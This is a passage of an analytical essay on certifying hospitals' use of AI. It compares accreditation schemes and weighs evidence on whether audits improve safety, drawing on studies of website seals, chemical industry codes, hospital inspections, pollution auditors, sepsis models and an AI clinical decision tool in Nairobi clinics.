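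Specialisation should help with the problem Legara and colleagues identified. A reviewer who deals only with imaging knows what a good local test of an X-ray program looks like and which shortcuts a busy department is likely to take. A general hospital reviewer may have to inspect a billing tool and a cancer detector on the same day.

The standards come from the *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, a voluntary formal guideline that the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved in 2026 with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The ACR insists that its documents do not themselves set the legal standard of care. But the guideline's preamble cites a concurring opinion from a 2003 Arizona appeal, which held that guidelines from specialist medical bodies are useful in deciding what duty a doctor owed. A hospital that had never tested its X-ray program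 might have the guideline cited against it in court after a missed cancer.

Accreditation will replace a badge that is easier to earn. Since 2024 the ACR has recognised radiology facilities under a programme called ARCH-AI, and Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* counted 22 health systems with 965 facilities in it. AHRA, the association of imaging managers, explains that the programme recognises organisations that "attest" to having the right governance, testing and monitoring in place, so the badge relies on facilities' own statements. The ACR planned from the start to retire it once accreditation existed, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. If many facilities with the badge fail their first accreditation, hospitals' own statements about AI deserve less trust than they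 now get.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and DCB0160

ISO/IEC 42001 and England's DCB0160 both originated outside American health care, and they differ greatly from each other. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI. It requires the organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their likely effects on people, act on what it finds, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, event logs and using a system as its maker intended. An organisation may omit a control if it justifies doing so in writing.

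Certification follows the usual pattern for management system standards. An auditor first reads the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with an audit at least once a year in between, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw it if the organisation persistently fails to meet the standard. The expiry and withdrawal rules are a strength. Letting the organisation propose the scope is a weakness, because a hospital group could certify its research department and leave out its emergency rooms. The certificate states the scope, but the organisation may not emphasise it in a press release.

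Net Health (2026), which sells software to health care providers, announced in June that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Its customers may reasonably conclude that the company manages AI in an orderly way, but they learn nothing about whether their own staff can use the software safely. Legara and colleagues place ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks that focus mostly on an AI system or on the organisation that develops and manages it.

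DCB0160 is much closer to what Legara and colleagues want, because a hospital must apply it to each digital tool. The hospital appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. The hospital also keeps a hazard log of the ways the tool could injure a patient there and what it has done about each, and writes a safety case before the tool goes live. If the hospital kept the log honestly for the X-ray program, it would list the empty chair on Sunday night as a hazard.

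Although England's DCB0160 is the most specific of these requirements, there is very little outside checking of it. Nobody issues a DCB0160 certificate, and the hospital approves its own safety case. In the NHS survey, most of the installations with known status had no safety case.

| Scheme | Who applies or must comply | What an outsider examines | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission certificate | Any health care organisation | The general process, records of sampled AI tools, and staff who use them | First health network certified in July 2026 |
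| URAC accreditation | Users and developers of health care AI | Risk management, business management and performance monitoring | First three awards made in August 2026 |
| ACR accreditation | Radiology facilities | Governance, security, local testing, training and monitoring | Ten pilot sites due in early 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI | The management system, within a stated scope | Available since the end of 2023 |
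| DCB0160 | Health organisations in England | Usually nothing, as the organisation assesses itself | In force, with large gaps in compliance |

### One requirement compared: monitoring after go-live

All five expect a hospital to keep monitoring an AI tool after installing it, but they ask for different things. Suppose a software update in March makes the X-ray program miss 20% of cancers, up from 10%.

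The Joint Commission's certificate grew out of its guidance with CHAI, under which the hospital should regularly validate its tools, compare their outputs with known results, and have a process for reporting persistent errors to its leaders and the vendor. The Joint Commission and CHAI want tools that drive clinical decisions to be checked more often than those that help with paperwork. They also want the vendor to have a channel for warning the hospital of updates, which might prompt an extra check in March. But the guidance doesn't specify how often the hospital must check its tools or how inaccurate a tool must be before the hospital has to act. Judging from the first review, the Joint Commission would look at the hospital's evaluation data for the program if it chose that program for a tracer.

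The American College of Radiology's guideline (2026) is firmer. It tells facilities to monitor performance for drift and safety problems and to "define stop rules". A stop rule sets in advance when to switch the program off, such as after a certain number of missed cancers in a quarter. Deciding in advance matters because a department that has come to depend on a program will be tempted to keep using it for another month. In an earlier paper, summarised by the College, several radiology societies suggested re-evaluating every model at least once a year and preferably more often. A yearly check in February would leave the fault from March in place for eleven months.

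URAC's reviewers also assess performance monitoring, on both the user and developer tracks. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves more to the applicant, which must decide what to measure, how and how often, and keep records of the results. An auditor checks that the applicant followed its own plan. If a hospital chose to measure only how quickly the program runs, a good auditor should challenge that choice.

DCB0160 instead requires the organisation to collect and review reports of safety concerns and incidents after a tool goes live. This works well for a program that crashes or mixes up two patients, because someone notices at once. But a missed tumour causes no incident on the day, and the error may go unnoticed until the cancer has grown. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, by the Royal College of Radiologists, recommends checks for British imaging departments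 that could fill part of this gap, but it is professional guidance and does not lead to a certificate.

Even a diligent hospital would see too few cases to detect the fault quickly. If it sees 60 lung cancers a year, or five a month, the faulty update raises the expected number of misses from one every two months to one a month. By May, nobody could tell that increase from bad luck. If twenty such hospitals pooled their results, they would see 100 cancers a month, and misses would rise from about 10 a month to about 20, which should cause concern by the end of April. Certifying each hospital separately does not get their results pooled.

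The American College of Radiology has built a registry called Assess-AI. A hospital sends it anonymised data, including the AI program's finding and the radiologist's written report. A language model extracts the radiologist's conclusion from the report. The registry then calculates how often that conclusion matches the AI's finding and compares the hospital with others that use AI for the same task. Hospital staff can investigate the disagreements. The registry already covers tools that look for collapsed lungs, brain haemorrhages and several other conditions.

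Agreement between radiologists and the program doesn't show that the program is accurate, though. If radiologists see the program's answer before they write their reports, some will follow it, and a tumour that both the radiologist and the program miss counts as agreement. Errors are most likely to be missing from the registry in the departments that rely most heavily on the program. A hospital can reduce the problem by having radiologists read a sample of scans without seeing the program's answer, but this takes up their time, and the hospital is already short of radiologists.

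### What is known about results

The direct evidence on AI deployer certificates so far describes the reviews but not what happened to patients afterwards. The Joint Commission's first certificate for a health network is under five months old, URAC's first awards are about four months old, and the ACR has yet to accredit anyone. Missed cancers can go undetected for longer than that. Hackensack Meridian Health's announcement lists the areas the Joint Commission evaluated but gives no figures for errors or patient outcomes, before or after the review.

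The older schemes provide little of the missing evidence about safety. ARCH-AI's count of 965 facilities shows only how many joined, and the NHS survey counted documents rather than injuries. For now, the nearest substitute is the much longer records of the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation and the older ISO standards.

Incident reports could provide better evidence, if the schemes arrange for it. Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI includes voluntary reporting of AI-related safety events as one of its seven elements. Hospitals would send reports to an independent body that shares the lessons without identifying anyone. None of the certificate's five areas has incident reporting in its heading, although monitoring may include it. Confidentiality encourages hospitals to be frank, and it is probably the right choice for learning how AI goes wrong. But if the reports don't record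 whether each hospital held a certificate, researchers can't use them to find out whether certified hospitals have fewer accidents.

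## The case that certificates record paperwork rather than safety

Sceptics doubt that outcome data, once it exists, will show that certification makes AI safer. They argue that a hospital applies for a certificate because customers, insurers or regulators want one, so it may care more about passing than about changing how it works. The auditor comes for a few days, reads documents the hospital prepared for the visit and talks to staff who have rehearsed. Because the hospital pays the auditor, who hopes for repeat business, the auditor has little reason to look for problems. Afterwards, a purchasing manager or health official who might have asked difficult questions sees the certificate and doesn't ask them. The sceptics conclude that the hospital is no safer than before and that fewer people are checking it.

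The sceptics' argument depends on every one of these steps. If auditors could see ordinary practice, the hospital's reason for applying wouldn't matter. And if nobody relied on certificates, one that recorded only paperwork would waste money without endangering anyone.

Accusations made in 2026 against Delve, an American start-up, describe how data-security certification can become a matter of paperwork. Companies that want contracts with governments or large firms often need a SOC 2 report, which accountants issue after reviewing a company's security controls, or a certificate under the information security standard ISO 27001. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* explains that such evidence can decide who wins the contract. Delve promised to use AI to get customers through the process in days, and said in January that it had more than 1,000 of them. In *Delve*, an anonymous accuser called deepdelver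 alleges that customers became "compliant" by saving pre-filled forms and that Delve drafted the auditors' assessments itself. The whistleblower also claimed that audit firms rubber-stamped the reports, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Y Combinator, which had backed the company, quietly dropped it, as MIT's student newspaper reported in *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (The Tech, 2026). Delve denies the accusations, which remain unproven, but if they are true, readers could not have detected the problem from the certificates.

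### When practice departs from the paper

Researchers who study organisations use the term "decoupling" when an organisation holds a certificate but its daily practice departs from what the standard requires. This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose the hospital with the X-ray program adopts a rule that a radiologist will read every low-ranked scan by the end of the next day. Then two radiologists leave and the backlog grows, but the rule stays in the hospital's written procedures because nobody has a reason to remove it.

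Decoupling costs a hospital least where an outsider can hardly see the practice, which helps to explain which rules it will neglect. Suppose following this rule costs $200,000 a year in radiologists' time, and losing the certificate would cost the hospital $1 million. If the reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing that nobody follows the rule, neglecting it saves $200,000 at an expected cost of $50,000. If the chance is 50%, the expected cost rises to $500,000, and following the rule is cheaper.

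Many AI oversight practices are hard to verify from records. A reviewer can easily confirm that a hospital has an AI committee, and can recalculate the results of a local test if the hospital kept the data. It is much harder to tell whether a radiologist examined the eightieth low-ranked scan of the evening or glanced at it and clicked, because both leave the same entry in the log, except perhaps for the time taken. The sceptics' objection therefore applies more to human oversight than to local testing. This is a problem for deployer certification, which is supposed to cover what tests of the model alone cannot, including human oversight.

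Vague standards make decoupling even easier. Langenbucher (2026) points out in *AI Gatekeepers*, a study of the firms that audit and certify AI, that the meanings of "fairness" and "explainability" are far less settled than those of the terms financial auditors use. A hospital can answer a vague requirement with an equally vague policy, and the auditor will struggle to show that it falls short. Field research on how often certified organisations decouple has looked at firms certified under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard.

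### Who wants a seal most

A hospital with a poor reputation has more to gain from a certificate than a famous teaching hospital that patients already trust. If the certificate is easy to get, the hospital with the poor reputation may also be more eager to apply. Economists call this adverse selection. It can make a certificate misleading, because certified hospitals are then less safe on average than uncertified ones.

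Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, gives an exact condition. Seeing a seal should raise a customer's confidence in a website only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

To test this, Edelman took about half a million of the most visited websites and compared those that held a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with those that didn't. The data on trustworthiness came from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the sites without it. In terms of the condition above, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites held the seal, and about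 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures would have trusted a site less on seeing the seal.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. A more serious problem is that SiteAdvisor penalised some practices that TRUSTe allowed, such as sending a customer hundreds of emails a week, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still count as untrustworthy. Edelman answers that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Complicated sites might also have had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, but sites with the TRUSTe seal still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

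TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version of the research appeared. It said its process was rigorous, 12% of applicants failed, and all the others had to change something before they got the seal. Those figures don't contradict Edelman's, because TRUSTe could require changes from everyone and still overlook what matters most to users. TRUSTe's record after certification was also weak. By Edelman's count, it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything as a result.

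The Better Business Bureau examined applicants for its BBBOnLine seal in more detail than TRUSTe did, and only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in the sample were untrustworthy. The sample is too small to show that BBBOnLine's holders were better than average, but they were clearly not worse than average, as TRUSTe's were. However, the scheme had issued only 631 certificates, and it built up a backlog before closing to new applicants. Accreditors that hope to certify the use of AI in thousands of hospitals will face the same choice between examining applicants closely and processing them quickly.

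Early results can also mislead. None of the 28 sites that held TRUSTe's seal in January 1998 counted as untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 holders in January 2006 did. (Edelman had only recent measurements and had to assume that the sites' practices hadn't changed.) Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so untrustworthy sites that join later benefit from the reputation the seal gained from its good first members. The first health networks to have their use of AI certified may well be among the best run, which would make the certificate more attractive to the worst-run networks.

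The American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practice, around 1990. Nash, in a chapter published by the National Academies, observes that trade associations have imposed such codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe. After an accident, a distrusted firm can point to its membership in the code as proof that it took care.

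A comparison of members with other firms uses emissions data that the Environmental Protection Agency collected from 1987 to 1996. It covers 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. It weights each chemical by its toxicity and measures each plant's emissions against those expected for its size and line of business. Large firms and those with well-known names were more likely to be members, and so were firms that polluted more than their peers.

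The members did not catch up either, because after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their branch of the industry. This difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for fixed differences between firms. The data show no sign that membership helped, though they do not firmly establish that it slowed improvement. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, and a trade association that looked only at its own members could easily have credited the code for the decline.

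Careful members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Responsible Care also had no outside auditor in those years and no explicit penalty for ignoring the code. This made it more like the radiologists' ARCH-AI badge, for which facilities attest to their own compliance, than the Joint Commission's certificate. The evidence is therefore stronger against unverified promises than against audits.

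### What an inspector sees

Sceptics argue that organisations behave differently when auditors are watching. One way to test this is to check whether hospitals change during an inspection. The Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation surveys of hospitals are unannounced. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients who arrived in the week of a survey with those who arrived in the three weeks before or the three weeks after. The records came from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, and all the patients had Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older Americans.

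Of some 245,000 patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of nearly 1.5 million admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 800 admissions in survey weeks. The margin of error runs from almost zero to 0.22 points, but when Barnett and his colleagues shuffled the survey dates at random 1,000 times, the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the changes they found with the false dates. In major teaching hospitals, the gap was 0.38 points. Death rates returned to their previous level after the surveyors left.

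The drop in deaths during surprise inspections partly supports the sceptics, because it suggests that staff become more careful once they hear inspectors have arrived, and that even a surprise inspection doesn't show how a hospital normally runs. But it also weakens their case, since tidier paperwork would not have kept anyone alive. Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Admissions stayed about the same, so the hospitals were not turning patients away, and the other measures, which included bowel infections and deaths after cardiac arrest, did not change significantly. The research compares weeks with and without inspections, so it doesn't show whether accredited hospitals lose fewer patients than others.

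An auditor who wants to see ordinary practice should therefore look at what happened before staff began preparing for the visit. That is easier for AI than for most hospital work, because the software keeps logs. The auditor could pick a Sunday from three months earlier and check how long a radiologist took to respond to each alarm from the X-ray program.

Unannounced inspections do not always reveal more than announced ones. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, ran a trial in 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals. They gave every hospital a date for a meeting with its managers, and every hospital assumed that surveyors would inspect it in the two days before. The surveyors came when expected at 11 randomly chosen hospitals and about three months early at the other 12.

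The surveyors made 16,202 judgements, using 113 indicators of whether staff were following the accreditation standards. Ehlers and his colleagues had expected surprise visits to raise the share of failures from 5% to 10%. The share was 4.0% in the hospitals that had no warning and 3.5% in those that did. That difference could easily be chance, and the margin of error rules out a difference close to the five points they expected.

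But the hospitals had little reason to prepare for announced visits, because they had agreed to take part on the understanding that the results would stay private and would not affect their accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues concede that managers who knew the date may not have prepared for it. They also describe the threshold for accreditation as relatively low, and about 96% compliance in both groups left little for a surprise visit to uncover. An earlier pilot in two Australian accreditation programmes, which they cite, suggested that more organisations would fail if surveyors came at short notice. The Danish trial is good evidence that surprise adds little when nothing is at stake. To benefit from surprise visits, an AI accreditor also needs a standard that some applicants fail and a certificate that they mind losing.

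### Who pays the auditor

Auditors traditionally answer the charge that they go easy on paying clients by saying that they have a reputation to protect, and that an auditor with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk it for one. Langenbucher reviews the long debate about this argument in financial markets, where critics point out that it fails if outsiders can't tell when an auditor has missed something, or if the auditor depends too heavily on one client's fees.

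Both failures are likely in AI. New audit firms have no reputation to lose, and Langenbucher thinks some may find it rational to compete by being lenient. Established firms have plenty to lose, but they may also sell consulting to the companies they audit. A large hospital accreditor also has a reputation to protect, but if a hospital's careless use of the X-ray program delays a diagnosis by a year, the patient may never learn that the program was involved, let alone that someone had certified the hospital's use of it.

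The best evidence that how auditors are paid matters, and that changing it can help, comes from a trial of industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the two-year trial, which was run with the state's pollution regulator. Heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The rules already included many of the usual safeguards: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

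These safeguards had achieved little. Plants could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the cost of taking the measurements. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely read them.

All 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit took part in the trial. Half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The other half got a reform with four parts:

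- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for real measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency went back unannounced to a random 20% of the sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the repeat measurements.

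Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract the regulator's attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at plants covered by the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from finding more honest auditors.

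The reform also reduced pollution. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visit found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants with the reform. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations and could now identify the plants committing them. Few studies of auditing measure its effect on the harm that the audit is supposed to prevent.

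Defenders of certification can therefore reply that the sceptics have found fixable faults in the design of certificates. For hospital AI, an independent body could assign the reviewers and pay them from a common fund. A second team could revisit one hospital in five and repeat part of the review. Langenbucher proposes less drastic changes for AI certifiers. They would follow rules on independence and competence modelled on those for the European Union's notified bodies (private or public bodies that governments authorise to assess products). The client would also have an internal committee with the expertise to deal with its certifiers.

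The reply has limits. Duflo and colleagues introduced their four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. An accreditor that set up a central fund but skipped the repeat visits might not get the same result. Repeat visits also work best when there is something definite to measure. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar figures, but two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a hospital's oversight is adequate.

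The largest difference may be that the Gujarat audits were compulsory. A plant that skipped its audit risked closure, and the regulator could cut off its water and electricity. An American hospital that dislikes its assigned reviewer can withdraw its application for an AI certificate or apply to a rival accreditor. As long as the schemes are voluntary, an accreditor that adopts the Gujarat reforms alone may lose customers and achieve little else.

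### Suing the certifier

Certifiers might be more careful if people harmed by their mistakes could sue them. Edelman suggested allowing such lawsuits over website seals, at least for the worst errors, because a certifier currently earns a fee for each site it accepts and loses nothing when it is wrong.

A European court case tested how much a certifier has to check. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone. It had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body, which had to assess PIP's compliance before PIP could put the CE mark on its implants. A patient sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany, arguing that inspecting PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine individual devices or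 go through the manufacturer's business records. It left national courts to decide on compensation.

The national courts then disagreed. Germany's highest civil court found that TÜV Rheinland had done its job and was entitled to rely on PIP's documents. French courts found it negligent for the same conduct, which opened the way to compensation for thousands of women. Sceptics of certification can cite the German decision, which comes close to limiting a certifier's job to reading the paperwork. European rules now require notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of medical devices.

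The liability of AI certifiers is similarly uncertain. As Langenbucher explains, the European Union's revised product liability rules treat software as a product and its provider as a manufacturer, so a victim can claim against the provider without proving negligence. Certifiers manufacture nothing, so these rules don't cover them. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry insurance, but doesn't specify whether it must cover injured third parties. Langenbucher thinks it more likely protects the provider that hired the notified body. A separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI would not have covered certifiers, and the European Commission withdrew it in October 2025. Victims therefore have to rely on national law to claim against a certifier, with results like those in the implant cases.

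Suing a deployer's certifier would be even harder. An injured patient would have to show that a careful reviewer would have refused the hospital a certificate, and that the refusal would have prevented the injury. If the hospital would have used the X-ray program without a certificate, the second point is almost impossible to prove.

One remedy is strict liability, which would make certifiers pay for harm even if they were not careless. Langenbucher argues against it. An AI certifier usually examines a narrow question, such as bias or documentation, with limited access to the model and data, so others can prevent most of the harm more cheaply. The rules are also too new and vague to predict who would win a lawsuit, which makes insurance expensive, and certifiers afraid of liability would demand needless precautions. These are good arguments against strict liability, but they don't rule out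 Edelman's more modest proposal, which would punish only certifiers that fell below a reasonable standard of care.

Langenbucher expects customers to read any AI certificate as approval of the whole product, so a narrow examination can mislead them even if the auditor has done nothing wrong. She wants certifiers to publish their testing methods and standards, along with a short certificate or score for each client, so that outsiders can see what the auditor examined. Edelman also wanted regulators to publish complaints about certified sites, as the American Department of Transportation does for airlines, and either measure would have given TRUSTe's users more information than its seal did.

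IANS warned after the Delve accusations that customers who relied on certificates may be liable if those certificates turn out to be flawed.

### What sceptics would use instead

Most sceptics still want to hold deployers accountable, but for harm rather than paperwork. The simplest way is to make deployers pay for the injuries they cause. A hospital that expects to pay for missed cancers has a reason to keep a radiologist on duty on Sunday nights, whatever its certificate covers. But liability only works if victims know they have a claim. A patient whose tumour went unnoticed will seldom find out that a program ranked the scan low, and if the patient does, the hospital and the program's maker can each blame the other. Lawsuits also take years, and by the time one ends the hospital may have replaced the program.

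An insurer that covered hospitals against AI errors could act sooner, by charging careless hospitals more. Unlike an accreditor, it would lose money if it misjudged them. But it needs a record of past losses to set the price, and for most medical uses of AI that record is short. Models also change so quickly that old claims are a poor guide to new ones. An insurer without good data may ask for a certificate instead. Langenbucher mentions that insurers might insist on outside auditors to reduce their exposure, in which case the hospital would again be buying a certificate because someone else wants to see one.

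Mandatory incident reporting would help build the missing record. Its strong advantage over an audit is that reports come from ordinary working days and from many hospitals at once. The European Union's AI Act will require it for high-risk systems. But staff can only report incidents they recognise, and they can rarely recognise a missed tumour. A hospital that searches hard for its errors will also report more of them, and may look more dangerous than one that doesn't search. The careful chemical firms may have had the same problem. If regulators punish hospitals for reporting many incidents, hospitals will report fewer without becoming safer.

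Inspectors could also ignore the paperwork and measure results, as the technicians in Gujarat did. For the X-ray program, they might count how many cancers the hospital missed and how long patients waited for a diagnosis. Denmark already publishes a lot of data on hospital performance, and Ehlers and colleagues suggest that this and public ownership reduce the need for outside inspection there. But a single hospital sees too few cancers for a reliable error rate, and a hospital that treats sicker patients will look worse than it is.

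An inspector can get around the small numbers by creating test cases. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. Airport security already does this by projecting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags. A hospital inspector could slip fifty old scans with known tumours into the queue and count how many the program and the radiologists catch between them. This would test how the hospital reads scans in practice, including on a Sunday night. It would also take radiologists away from real patients, and staff who learned of the test might read more carefully until it was over.

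## How much AI safety depends on who deploys the model

Certifying deployers can prevent only the harm that deployers cause or could have stopped. Researchers can find out how much harm that is by comparing hospitals that use the same model, or by studying one hospital before and after it changes how it uses a model.

The deployer probably matters more as models improve. Suppose the X-ray program puts 90 of every 100 cancers at the top of the queue in two hospitals. Radiologists read 95% of those scans the same day in the first hospital and 50% in the second, so about 86 patients get a same-day reading in the first and 45 in the second. A better program that flagged 99 cancers would give the second hospital only four or five more same-day readings, while reading the scans as promptly as the first hospital does would give it about 40 more. With a poor program that flagged only 30 cancers,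 the same change in promptness would add about 13.

### One sepsis model in several hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals try to catch early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen one who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. An outside test published in 2021 found an AUROC of 0.63, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes as far below the advertised performance. In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared the model's performance in nine hospitals of one network. Later researchers cite their work as evidence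 that performance depends on how common sepsis is in a hospital and how complicated its patients' cases are.

The first version also had a weakness that affected every hospital using it. It counted antibiotic orders as a warning sign, although a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. One competent evaluator could have found this weakness on behalf of all the hospitals.

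Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To compare the systems fairly, they found for each one the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

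| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate among the visits analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms per 1,000 visits without sepsis | 170 | 120 | 60 | 40 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

No single alarm threshold would have suited all four hospitals. Michigan missed 40% of cases with its threshold of 14 and would have missed more with Emory's threshold of 37. Emory's staff would have had to deal with more false alarms if they had used Michigan's threshold. An examiner who approves the model for the whole country can warn hospitals about this tradeoff but can't choose each hospital's threshold.

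The results also show that a hospital can't predict how a model will perform from its disease rate alone, so it has to test the model. Alarms are usually less reliable where a disease is rarer. But MetroHealth had less than half Michigan's sepsis rate, and a larger share of its alarms were right because the model raised far fewer false alarms there.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences. The model seems better at spotting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital than on a ward. Michigan and Oregon's data came only from specialist centres, which tend to treat more complicated cases. The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, which some hospitals get sooner than others, so the researchers had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. These explanations are plausible, but four health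 systems are too few to show how much each factor matters.

The same results also give some support to model approval. The new version did better than the old one in all four systems. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92, so the gap between the best and worst sites roughly halved. Local tuning may explain some of the improvement, but nobody tested the new version without it. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. As deployers, those still using the old version decide whether to switch, and switching may do more good than any amount of staff training.

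Comparisons between separate sepsis studies are less trustworthy because a model's measured accuracy can change a lot with the definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found. Wong and colleagues used one definition throughout, but it relied partly on doctors' orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so a hospital where doctors order these readily may record more sepsis. They also measured accuracy, not deaths, so their results don't show that patients were safer in one system than in another.

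Results can vary within a single hospital too. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined which measurements distinguished patients with sepsis from other patients. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the measurements showed a statistically significant difference, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Differences in the number of patients may explain some of that gap. But simple scoring rules also performed worse in departments where the measurements they use were less informative, while machine learning models held up better. A hospital that tests a tool only in its emergency department may therefore learn little about how well it works in other wards.

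### The same tool before and after coaching

The sepsis research compares hospitals that differ in many ways. Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, provides a different kind of evidence because it changed how its own staff used a tool.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. In January 2025 Penda introduced a version of its AI Consult tool that sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal in response. The officer can ignore a yellow signal but must acknowledge a red one, and may then continue without changing anything. Officers had to click a button to use an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

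*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the AI tool. The tool ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from.

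In the main period, from March to mid-April, clinicians with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues without it. About one fewer visit in every 14 had a treatment error. Clinicians with the tool also made 31.8% fewer errors in taking patients' histories and 10.3% fewer in ordering tests.

In the first month, clinicians who could see the tool's warnings had done hardly better than those who couldn't. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda had trained the clinicians at the start but had not yet pressed them to use the tool.

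Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to help the others, discussed real cases in training sessions, and showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. It also persuaded them to write their notes during the visit, because some had been sending patients to collect medicines before the tool could check the prescription. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

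The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% in the main period, and the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6.4% to 16.0%. But chance alone would produce differences this large about 7% of the time for treatment errors and 18% for diagnostic errors, according to a rough calculation from the published margins of error. The benefit for test ordering shrank slightly. The fall in unresolved warnings is firmer evidence that the clinicians changed how they worked.

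Other things changed besides the coaching. During the first month Penda found that the tool was too slow in busy clinics, and rewrote the software so that responses took less than three seconds on average. It also adjusted the model's instructions to prevent needless warnings, and by March the clinicians had more practice. It is therefore hard to say whether an accreditor should insist on coaching or on faster software. But Penda and the supplier of its records system made all these changes while the underlying model stayed the same, so this uncertainty barely weakens the broader claim that deployment matters.

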